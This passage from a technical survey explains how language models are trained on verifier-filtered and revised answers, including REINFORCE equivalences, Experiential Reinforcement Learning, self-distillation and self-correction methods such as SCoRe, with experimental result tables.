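A *policy gradient* method changes a model's weights in the direction that increases its expected reward. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, the expected reward is the pass rate. REINFORCE, a basic method of this kind, estimates the direction from N sampled answers:

g = (1/N) Σ_i r_i ∇ log p_θ(y_i | x)

The term ∇ log p_θ(y_i | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of answer y_i fastest. Rejected answers have r_i = 0, so they add nothing to the sum. Zelikman and colleagues noted that STaR's filter has the same effect.

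The first step of fine-tuning on the K accepted answers uses the average of their log-probability gradients. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the REINFORCE update from all N sampled answers is K/N times this fine-tuning update, so for a single problem both point in the same direction.

Many reinforcement-learning methods also subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each r_i. If the verifier accepts 2 answers out of 10, accepted answers then have weight 0.8 and rejected ones −0.2. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, usually reduces noise, and lets rejected answers contribute to the update. In plain expert iteration, rejected answers become less likely only because accepted ones become more likely.

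The match with REINFORCE holds only for the first training step, when the model being trained is still the one that wrote the answers. After that, fine-tuning continues on the same stored answers, while online reinforcement learning generates new ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training on accepted answers alone keeps a model close to the distribution they came from, which limits its progress until it generates new answers. In ReST-EM, the match holds only in the first round, because later rounds restart from the base model but use answers written by a trained model.

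Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that the later steps still raise a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the proof. It writes the new model's pass rate, Z_θ(x), as an average over the old model's answers, each weighted by the ratio u = p_θ(y | x) / p(y | x). Since u is never smaller than 1 + log u,

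Z_θ(x) ≥ Z(x) + Σ_y p(y | x) r(x, y) log u

Apart from a scale factor and a constant, the right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective. The bound is exact at the start, when u = 1, but loosens as the model changes. If the model fits q exactly in the pencil example, u is 5 for every accepted answer. The bound then guarantees a pass rate of only 0.52, although the true rate is 1. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the training examples, and report that this can improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

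### How a cap changes the objective

Dividing by K instead of N makes no difference to the direction for one problem, but it changes the balance between problems. Davis and Recht show that the average of ∇ log p_θ(y | x) over accepted answers is the gradient of the *log* pass rate:

∇ log Z(x) = ∇Z(x) / Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

If every problem supplies the same number of accepted answers, fine-tuning starts by raising the sum of the log pass rates, so an improvement from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as an improvement from 50% to 100% on another. If the program instead keeps every accepted answer, a problem x with pass rate Z(x) supplies about N × Z(x) of them from N samples. This multiplies the problem's gradient, ∇ log Z(x), by a factor proportional to Z(x). Since Z(x) ∇ log Z(x) = ∇Z(x), fine-tuning then starts by raising the sum of the pass rates themselves.

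Suppose a round draws 32 samples for each of two problems, an easy one with a pass rate of 0.5 and a hard one with a pass rate of 0.01. The chance of at least one accepted answer to the hard problem is 1 − 0.99^32, or about 27.5%, so in nearly three rounds out of four the hard problem would add nothing to the training data. The last column of the table shows how strongly training favours a one-point gain in the pass rate on the hard problem, relative to the same gain on the easy one.

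| Rule | Expected examples, easy problem | Expected examples, hard problem | Weight on a one-point gain, hard relative to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every accepted answer | 16 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Keep at most 10 | about 10 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Keep one if there is any | about 1 | 0.275 | about 14 |
| Sample until one is accepted | 1 | 1 | 50 |

ReST-EM's cap of 10 thus moves the objective only a small part of the way towards the log pass rate. The cap removes examples of the easy problem but can't add any of the hard one. If the program chooses the 10 at random, the mix of solutions to each problem stays the same. *CoTranslator* (2026) similarly proves that limiting the number of attempts changes which questions enter the training set but not the distribution of accepted answers to each.

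Sampling until an answer is accepted gives the exact log objective, but the hard problem then needs 100 samples on average and the easy one needs 2. With a fixed number of samples, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over the accepted answers raises a weighted sum of pass@k values,

pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + … + pass@N / N

This sum approaches the log pass rate, up to a constant, as N grows. More samples therefore give more weight to rare successes, as well as making the estimate less noisy.

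Researchers disagree about whether it is better to maximize the log of the pass rate or the pass rate itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that the log is the principled choice because ordinary supervised training also maximizes a log probability. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the log. They point out that under either objective, a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum, where all its probability is on correct answers.

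A real model stops short of that optimum, so the weighting can affect which problems it learns. In the experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, models trained with the log-like objective used repeated sampling at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained with GRPO, a common online method. Those experiments drew new answers throughout training, so they are only indirect evidence about the best cap for a loop that trains on stored answers.

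## How is a revised answer distilled into the model that made the mistake?

Revision can supply accepted answers to problems on which plain sampling finds none. As in the pencil example, the program stores an accepted revision with only the question, so the generator has to learn to produce the answer without the feedback used in the revision.

Suppose the generator solves a problem once in a thousand attempts under its normal prompt, but once in five when the prompt includes an error message. With 32 plain samples, the chance of at least one accepted answer is about 3%. If 16 of those samples are first attempts and 16 are revisions, the chance is about 97%. This advantage comes entirely from the error message, because a revision that still had a one-in-a-thousand success rate would be no better than another plain sample.

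### What the change of prompt costs

Let c be the extra context in the prompt. Accepted revisions follow the distribution

q_rev(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | x, c) r(x, y) / Z_rev(x)

where p(c | x) is the probability that a failure on x leads to the context c, and Z_rev(x) is the pass rate of revisions. Fine-tuning asks the model to reproduce q_rev without seeing c. Plain filtering has an easier target, because its distribution q is the closest one to the original model that always passes the verifier. The distance to the revised answers is the distance to q plus a second term:

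KL(q_rev ‖ p) = −log Z(x) + KL(q_rev ‖ q)

In the pencil example, q gave probability 0.75 to computing 60 − 17 and 0.25 to setting aside a full box. If the feedback steers revisions towards the second method and reverses these probabilities, the extra term is about 0.55. The total distance rises from 1.61 to 2.16, although both distributions contain only correct answers. The model has to move further to match these off-policy targets, which may disturb its behaviour on other problems.

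A revision may also rely on a fact that the question does not contain. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, the model guesses, and the feedback gives the day as Thursday. The model revises its answer to "Thursday" and the verifier accepts it. Once the program removes the feedback, this example teaches the model to name a day it cannot know. The risk is greater with STaR's rationalization because the extra context is the answer itself.

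Some missing facts are safe to learn because they hold for every question. If a game marks holes with the letter C without explaining it, the feedback after a fall reveals a rule that also holds in the next game, so training can store it in the weights. Distillation should therefore work best when feedback reveals something general about the task.

### Training on answers to written comments

An early version of the procedure, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), used comments from people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) applied it to summarizing Reddit posts, a task with no answer key. For each of 5,000 posts, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family wrote a summary, and an annotator described its most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five refinements based on the post, the summary and the comment.

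The program prompted the same model with five differently worded questions about whether each of the five refinements had incorporated the feedback, and kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes". A GPT-3 model was then fine-tuned to produce that refinement from the post alone.

This filter was weak. Human evaluators preferred its choice to a randomly chosen refinement 56% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, but they preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65% of the time. Even so, Scheurer and colleagues found that training on refinements matched or beat training on summaries written by people. When they added a reward model to pick the best of 64 outputs, evaluators preferred the result to a human-written summary 50.8% of the time.

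The derivation of ILF removes the change of prompt from the objective by making an assumption. The ideal target gives better summaries a higher probability. Since the refinements come from a different distribution, each training example should be weighted by its target probability divided by its sampling probability. The sampling probability can't be computed, because it sums over every possible first summary and comment. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that it is constant, which removes the correction for off-policy data.

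The generator must also be able to use feedback. In a test that asked models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time, and even smaller models did so less than 2% of the time.

ILF replaces written demonstrations with written comments, so people still read every training output. Data collection and human evaluation for the study cost $40,000. The critique-and-revise stage of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) doesn't need people to comment on each answer. A model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a principle from a written list, and rewrites it. Fine-tuning then uses the rewritten answers without filtering them for correctness, so their quality depends on how well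 the model applies the principles.

### Experiential Reinforcement Learning

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL), from February 2026, takes its feedback from the environment in which the model acts and restores the filter. It combines distillation with online reinforcement learning. For each task x:

1. The model makes a first attempt y₁ and receives textual feedback f₁ and a reward r₁ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning updates the model on this attempt.
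2. If r₁ is below 1, the model writes a reflection Δ. Its prompt contains the task, the attempt, the feedback, the reward and a memory of a reflection that helped earlier.
3. The model makes a second attempt y₂ with only the task and the reflection in its prompt, and receives a reward r₂.
4. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt, and reinforcement learning updates the model on both. A reflection that led to a good enough result goes into the memory.
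5. A separate distillation update trains the model to produce y₂ from x alone, if r₂ is above zero.

The distillation loss is

L_distill(θ) = −E[ 1(r₂ > 0) log p_θ(y₂ | x) ]

where 1(r₂ > 0) equals 1 if the second attempt earned any reward and 0 otherwise. On tasks with partial credit, this is a lenient filter. A second attempt worth 0.4 enters the distillation data even if the first attempt was worth 0.8.

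In early experiments, Shi and colleagues applied revision to every attempt, including successful ones. Training became unstable and the model generalized less well. They attribute this partly to the model's reflections on its successes, which sometimes contained shortcuts that worked only for that instance. They also note that most of the reward early in training came from second attempts and reflections, so off-policy text dominated the updates. Revising only failures leaves successful attempts as purely on-policy data. Shi and colleagues report no figures for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

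The main experiments compared ERL with GRPO on three tasks. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target within eight moves. The prompts for both games leave out the rules, and arbitrary letters stand for the objects. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that need facts from several documents, which it finds with a search tool. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It received ten attempts per task, while ERL received about five first attempts and about five second attempts.

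The table gives average rewards after training. Every score comes from the normal prompt, without a reflection step.

| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
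| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

On Sokoban, the model trained with GRPO scored 0.06 and the one trained with ERL scored 0.87. The gap is so large partly because GRPO learned almost nothing. If every attempt in a group fails, each attempt's reward equals the group average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, whereas ERL can still learn from the feedback. The game also suits distillation, because what a model must discover (which letter is the box, and how boxes move) is the same in all 10,000 training layouts. Shi and colleagues expect the largest benefit where a model has to work out unknown rules. Olmo-3-7B gained much less on Sokoban, and only 0.03 on HotpotQA.

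The variant without reflection still makes two attempts, but the second prompt contains the whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better. With Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, this variant reached 0.59, so a plain retry accounts for much of the gain over GRPO. On FrozenLake, it did worse than GRPO. Removing memory made little difference except with Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake, where it eliminated the entire gain. Each game's test set has only 100 layouts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

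All of these variants keep the distillation update. Second attempts earned higher rewards than first attempts throughout training, which shows that the reflections helped while they were in the prompt. But reinforcement learning also updated the model on its first attempts, and all the updates change the same weights. The experiments therefore can't separate what distillation contributed from what reinforcement learning would have achieved with the same retries.

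### Isolating the removal of context

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step directly. Its method revises a single decision instead of a whole attempt. The model reviews its actions, identifies one that was a mistake, and writes a short lesson. The program resets the environment and replays the original actions up to that point, where the model chooses again with the lesson in its prompt. The model then continues the attempt, and later reflections can create more branches, forming a tree of attempts.

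Training uses two losses. One raises the probability of the revised action given the original history, without the lesson:

L_cf(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(a′ | h, x) ]

where h is the history up to the step in question and a′ is the revised action. The other loss is ordinary imitation of successful attempts, which preserves what the model can already do. As written, L_cf does not require the revised action to lead to success, so a mistaken lesson can enter the training data.

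In one comparison, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same revised actions with and without the lesson in the training prompt. Both versions started from a model already trained with GRPO, and neither received lessons during testing. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a specified product.

| Training | WebShop pass@1 | WebShop pass@128 | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 |
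|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 67.3% | 85.4% | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| Revised actions, lesson kept in the training prompt | 65.9% | 84.8% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| Revised actions, lesson removed | 66.4% | 89.2% | 65.3% | 78.4% |

On Sokoban, removing the lesson from the training prompt added about 5 points at pass@1 and 6 at pass@128. On WebShop, removing it helped only with many attempts. This is better evidence for the central step than the ERL results, because the two versions learned the same actions and differed only in the training prompt.

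A second comparison removed L_cf but still trained the model to imitate successes, including those found on revised branches. On ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, adding L_cf raised pass@128 by 2 to 4.7 points on three models and left pass@1 almost unchanged. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved 37.0% of the problems within 128 attempts after GRPO and 47.9% after further training with revisions, but its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 20.5% to 17.1%. The revisions thus enabled the model to solve new problems occasionally, but did not make it more reliable on each attempt.

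After additional GRPO training alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 70.7% of Sokoban puzzles on the first attempt. Inserting cycles of revision and distillation every 50 GRPO steps raised this to 78.7%, and raised pass@128 from 75.2% to 81.2%. The method needs an environment that can be reset and replayed exactly, which is possible for a puzzle or a program but often not for a live website.

### Matching probabilities instead of copying answers

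ERL and *Counterfactual Distillation* train on text that the model wrote with extra help. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on text that the model wrote from the normal prompt, and uses the feedback only to score it. The model first answers the question unaided. A second copy, with the feedback in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards those of the second copy.

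Suppose the model has written "60 − 17 =" in the pencil problem and gives "53" a probability of 0.7 and "43" a probability of 0.2. With a note in the prompt that 53 is wrong, the same model might give 0.05 and 0.85. Training shifts the first pair of numbers towards the second. The loss is a KL divergence at each position t of the unaided answer,

Σ_t KL( p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where f is the feedback and y_<t is the answer so far. This gives the model something to learn at every token, even if it never writes a complete correct revision. The training text is also on-policy. But the informed copy's probabilities are now the target, and this loss contains no check that they lead to a right answer.

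Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe a self-distillation method in which the model writes a revision with feedback in its prompt and learns to reproduce it without the feedback. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, explain that this method weights each revision by its *advantage*, which measures its reward relative to what the model would be expected to earn. Better revisions therefore affect the model's weights more, whereas ERL's distillation loss treats all revisions with a positive reward the same.

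Sun and colleagues compared versions of all three methods on Sotopia, in which two simulated people with private goals negotiate. Another language model supplied the scores and feedback. Probability matching alone collapsed on most measures. Combining it with GRPO improved the results, but they were still worse than those of Sun and colleagues' own method, which puts first answers and revisions into one group and reinforces the better ones. ERL's copying also did worse than their method, and they attribute this to noisy scores. Judging a negotiation is much more subjective than checking a Sokoban solution, so this result may not apply to tasks with exact verifiers.

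However, probability matching has also failed on questions with known answers. In *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), training with a plain version of it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average score on questions that require a search tool from 29.2 to 0.5, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 31.6 to 0.3. The same method raised both models' scores on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, though far less than GRPO did.

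Zheng and colleagues give the informed copy a smaller role. The model reflects on several attempts at the same task and condenses its reflections into a list of things to do and to avoid. The program then measures how much this list raises or lowers the probability of each action the model took. After scaling and clipping, this gives a score s for each action, which adjusts the GRPO advantage A of the whole attempt:

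A_action = A × (1 + λs)

The score is positive where the list supports the verdict on the attempt, for instance by making an action in a successful attempt more likely. The product λs lies between −1 and 1, so the adjustment can shrink or enlarge the update but can't reverse it. The informed copy therefore affects only how credit is shared among an attempt's actions, while the verifier determines whether the attempt is reinforced. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B from 84.4% with GRPO to 92.2%. On the search questions, the two methods were almost equal, at 43.8 and 43.7.

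### A rerun on software tasks

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (September 2026) tested an adaptation of ERL outside games. It trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 software tasks in which the model had to find and fix a fault in a real code repository, then evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 similar tasks.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
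| ERL adaptation | 45.6% |
| The model's own attempts, unfiltered | 47.0% |
| GRPO | 48.0% |
| Explanations only | 49.2% |

The ERL adaptation gained only 1.4 points, less than training on all attempts, including failures. The researchers suspect that the change of prompt limited the gain, because the model wrote its successful retries with a reflection in the prompt and then had to learn them without it. They did not test this explanation for ERL. Their description also mentions neither a memory nor reward updates on first attempts, so the adaptation may be weaker than the original method. With 500 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 2 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Still, none of the gains is close to the one on Sokoban. A lesson about one fault in one repository probably transfers less well than the rules of a game.

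The method in the last row of the table trains the model on explanations of its attempts instead of on revised answers. After each attempt, successful or not, the model writes a short explanation of which decision mattered, what the evidence for it was and when the lesson applies. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the explanation, given a summary of the attempt. The loss excludes the actions, so any improvement in them has to come from what the model learned by explaining. The method scored the same 49.2% when the researchers withheld the final test verdict from the prompt, so it did not need a verifier on these tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the paper gives two scores for the method, 26.8% in the abstract and 29.0% in the main text, against 25.3% for GRPO.

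Explanations can provide training data even when every attempt fails. The researchers trained separate models on individual tasks that the original model had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. These figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the original model may already have been that good. The improvement is clearer on a task that the original model had solved in 2 of 64 attempts, where the success rate reached 12%.

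## Can the skill of correcting be distilled too?

Experiential Reinforcement Learning and similar methods remove the failed attempt from the training prompt, so the model learns to answer correctly straight away. Other researchers leave the failed attempt in. The model then learns to look over an answer, find the mistake if there is one, and write a better answer. In the pencil example, the two kinds of training raise different probabilities:

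- Revised answer alone: log p("60 − 17 = 43" | question)
- Correction: log p("60 − 17 = 43" | question, "60 − 17 = 53", request to check)

Some versions also train the model to write the feedback that comes between the two answers.

A model that learned to correct its own answers could improve them on new questions, for which there is no answer key. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when nothing in the prompt shows whether the first answer was wrong. The model must judge whether an answer needs changing and then change it well, and it can learn the second skill without the first.

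### Second attempts on MATH

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether filtered fine-tuning teaches intrinsic self-correction. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 held-out MATH problems. After each answer, whether right or wrong, they used the same instruction to tell the model that there might be an error and ask for a corrected solution.

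In the adapted version of STaR, the model wrote two attempts at each problem and trained on the pairs in which a wrong first attempt was followed by a right second one. This process ran for three rounds. In *paired fine-tuning*, a program matched wrong and right answers to the same problem, and the model trained once on these artificial corrections. Each method also had a variant that added pairs in which both answers were right.

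| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct-to-correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired fine-tuning with correct-to-correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

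When the untrained model revised its answers, its score fell by 11.2 points because it changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. Training it with STaR on successful corrections raised this share to 35%, probably because every first attempt in the training data was wrong, so the data contained no examples of leaving a right answer unchanged.

Adding correct-to-correct pairs stopped the model from making most of its changes from right answers to wrong ones, but also halved the number of successful corrections. The net gain was 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. Paired fine-tuning without them did slightly better, correcting 27 answers and spoiling 18, but a difference of nine problems could easily be chance. When correct-to-correct pairs were added to paired fine-tuning, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

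### Distribution shift and collapse

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes of these failures. The first is *distribution shift*. The training data contain the original model's mistakes, but the model makes different mistakes as training changes it. During paired fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, even on held-out problems, but worse at correcting its own new attempts.

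The second cause is *collapse* to making no edits. A model can earn full marks on the training problems either by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to write its best answer the first time and then copy it. Only the first strategy involves learning to correct, but the training objective doesn't favour it over the second. After either kind of fine-tuning, the models often repeated their first answer unchanged.

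Fresh data solves the first problem but not the second. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own latest answers, its first and second answers both became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to usually keep its first answer.

### A two-stage online remedy

Their own method, SCoRe, uses online reinforcement learning in two stages:

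1. The model earns a reward for a right second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by perfecting the first attempt, so it has to learn to change its answers.
2. The model earns a reward for each attempt that is right. The second attempt also receives a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 10.

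In the second stage, a second attempt therefore gets a reward of 11 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right answer, and −10 if it spoils a right answer. Each attempt's update uses only that attempt's own reward. A wrong first attempt gets 0 even if the second attempt corrects it, so the model isn't rewarded for making a deliberate mistake first.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
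|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| STaR instead of online learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Online learning on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |

SCoRe corrected 29 of the 500 answers and spoiled 7, but much of its lead over the original model was already present on the first attempt. Training on single attempts gave 61.8%, so learning to correct added only 2.6 points to the best single-answer result, and it required writing two answers. Corrections still helped more than additional independent samples. With 32 solutions generated per problem and majority voting, accuracy rose by 10.5 points when half of the solutions were corrections and by 7.4 points when all were independent.

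When STaR was used in the second stage, starting from the first-stage model, it produced a gain of 2.2 points between attempts, the same as online learning without the first stage. Both attempts were less accurate with STaR, but the equal gain complicates the case against filtered fine-tuning, because it shows that the starting model matters for correction as well as the training method.

The first stage also needs a model that already changes its answers. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, applied this stage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the reward fell to zero. When this model's second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues argue that the penalty on changing the first attempt therefore held back the second as well. Their explanation is supported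 by the fact that training did not collapse when they fine-tuned the model beforehand to write second answers that differed from the first.

They replaced the penalty with a single reward for the whole sequence,

R = (r₂ − r₁) + ½ r₁ = r₂ − ½ r₁

where r₁ and r₂ are now the shares of unit tests that each program passes. This formula still pays more for a wrong program followed by a right one (1) than for two right ones (½). In practice, first attempts did not suffer. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the trained model solved 45.0% at the first attempt and 54.2% at the second. The untrained model, with three examples in its prompt, solved 43.8% and 44.6%. A separate corrector fine-tuned on stored corrections raised accuracy from 43.8% to 48.8%.

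Online training can't supply reasoning ability that a model lacks. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when models reasoned poorly in Korean, online training produced little real correction in that language.

### Small models and the strength of the verifier

Kumar and colleagues wanted one model to both judge and correct its answers. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) separated the two tasks in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, so we can see which one fails.

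The method trains a *reviser* on filtered data. For each wrong solution, the model is given a right solution to the same problem and critiques every step of the wrong one. A program discards critiques that are badly formed or don't end in the right answer. The model then uses each remaining critique to revise the wrong solution, and the program discards the critique if the revision is also wrong. With Gemma-7B on GSM8K, only 4,623 of 52,669 critiques survived. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to criticize the first faulty step and write a corrected solution without being given the right one.

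At test time, a verifier selects which answers go to the reviser. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K was 36.3% before any revision. With the answer key as the verifier, the trained reviser raised accuracy to 47.4%, while an untrained reviser reached only 37.7%. Filtered fine-tuning had thus taught the model to correct answers already identified as wrong. With GPT-4 as the verifier, the trained reviser reached 42.5%. With a verifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained from Gemma itself, using only right and wrong labels, it reached 36.7%, almost no improvement over the unrevised answers. In a similar test on LLaMA-2-13B, more training data for the reviser helped when GPT-4 or the answer key was the verifier, but not when the model's own verifier was used.

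A poor verifier can also make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a LLaMA model already trained with RFT, using GPT-3.5 as the verifier lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 31.5%, probably because GPT-3.5 marked many correct answers for revision.

In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) trained Phi3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They used a verifier only during training, a program that accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer. They varied which model wrote the first answers, whether the filter also kept pairs with two right answers, and where each round's fine-tuning started. The table gives Phi3-mini's best test scores over all rounds.

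| First answers from | Pairs kept | Fine-tuning starts from | First answers | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Wrong to right | Original model | 29.4% | 35.4% |
| Original model | Wrong to right | Previous model | 29.4% | 37.4% |
| Latest model | Wrong to right | Original model | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| Latest model | Wrong to right | Previous model | 39.2% | 39.4% |
| Latest model | Also right to right | Original model | 31.6% | 35.6% |
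| Latest model | Also right to right | Previous model | 29.4% | 35.6% |

With the stricter filter, fresh first answers gave better corrections than frozen ones. Keeping right-to-right pairs made the results worse, although similar pairs had helped Gemini. These two scores have margins of error of about 7 points, so the disagreement may be noise. The scores also come from a single run and are somewhat inflated because they are the best of several rounds on the test questions.

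The fourth row has the highest scores. Although training used only the corrections, the model's first answers rose by about 10 points, to almost the same level as its corrections. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the model had absorbed the process of correcting. The same pattern would appear if the model had merely learned to repeat its first answer, and their experiments don't rule this out. The smaller Qwen model gained less, and its best corrections (23.2%) were no better than its best first answers (24.4%).

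### A verifier that learns from the reference solution

Zhang and colleagues' verifier was weak partly because it learned from labels that mark a solution right or wrong but don't show where the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (May 2026), Wu and Raghunathan get this information from reference solutions instead. A model that can't find a flaw on its own often can when shown a correct solution, because comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem.

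Their verifier learns to imitate itself with the reference in view:

1. The generator, Qwen3-8B, writes a solution to a hard mathematics problem.
2. The verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, writes a verdict and an explanation of what is wrong.
3. Another copy of the verifier has the reference solution in its prompt. Training moves the first verifier's next-token probabilities towards those of the informed copy.
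4. Reinforcement learning also rewards the verifier when its verdict agrees with the answer key.

If x is the problem, y the generator's solution and y* the reference, the loss is

L(θ) = D( V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V(· | x, y, y*) ) + λ L_verdict(θ)

where V_θ is the verifier in training, V is the informed copy and D measures the distance between their distributions. Step 3 resembles the probability matching of Hübotter and colleagues, applied to feedback instead of answers. At use, the verifier works without the reference.

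Wu and Raghunathan tested it on two sets of about 150 problems. In 32 attempts at each problem, Qwen3-8B had solved those in the "hard" set less than 20% of the time and had never solved those in the "hardest" set. The generator revised each solution until the verifier accepted it, up to 20 times. Training the verifier while leaving the generator unchanged raised final accuracy on the hard set from 20.6% to 27.4%. The method also raised accuracy on difficult science questions that the generator had not solved during selection, from 1.5% without a verifier to 21.0%.

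Both the verdicts and the explanations contributed. To separate their effects, Wu and Raghunathan supplied correct verdicts from the answer key and varied only the feedback. On the hard set, untrained feedback gave 5.2 points more than a bare notice that the solution seemed wrong, and trained feedback added another 3.2.

In one problem, each term of a sequence after the 2,020th is the average of the previous 2,020. The generator took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2,020 terms, and the untrained verifier accepted this. The trained verifier rejected it and named the false assumption. In another case, the trained verifier objected to a figure of 140 hours and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure. It reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, so its feedback does not yet match a careful person's step labels.

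### Training the generator inside the revision loop

Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to improve the generator. They took a generator that had stopped improving under standard RLVR and trained it further in the revision loop, where it wrote a solution, received feedback from the verifier and revised. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the key, and the verifier stayed frozen.

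The accuracy of the generator's unaided first attempts rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard set. Continuing standard RLVR for the same number of steps did not improve accuracy, though each step of the revision loop generates more text and so may use more computation. With the verifier available at test time, accuracy on the hardest set reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the generator trained only with longer RLVR.

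The gain on first attempts is surprising, because the generator could have earned its reward by relying on the feedback. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from diagnoses improves reasoning more generally. Another possible explanation is that, as with ERL on Sokoban, revisions can earn rewards on problems where every unaided attempt fails. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

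A further comparison shows how much depended on the reference solutions. The table averages the hard and hardest sets.

| Generator training after standard RLVR | First attempt | After 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Revision loop with its own feedback, no references | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Revision loop with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

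The full method added 7.5 points to the generator's first attempts, and the generator gained 6.1 of those without any reference solutions, so most of the benefit came from practising revision against an answer key. The trained verifier made more difference when it was also available at inference.

### Whose mistakes, and how recent

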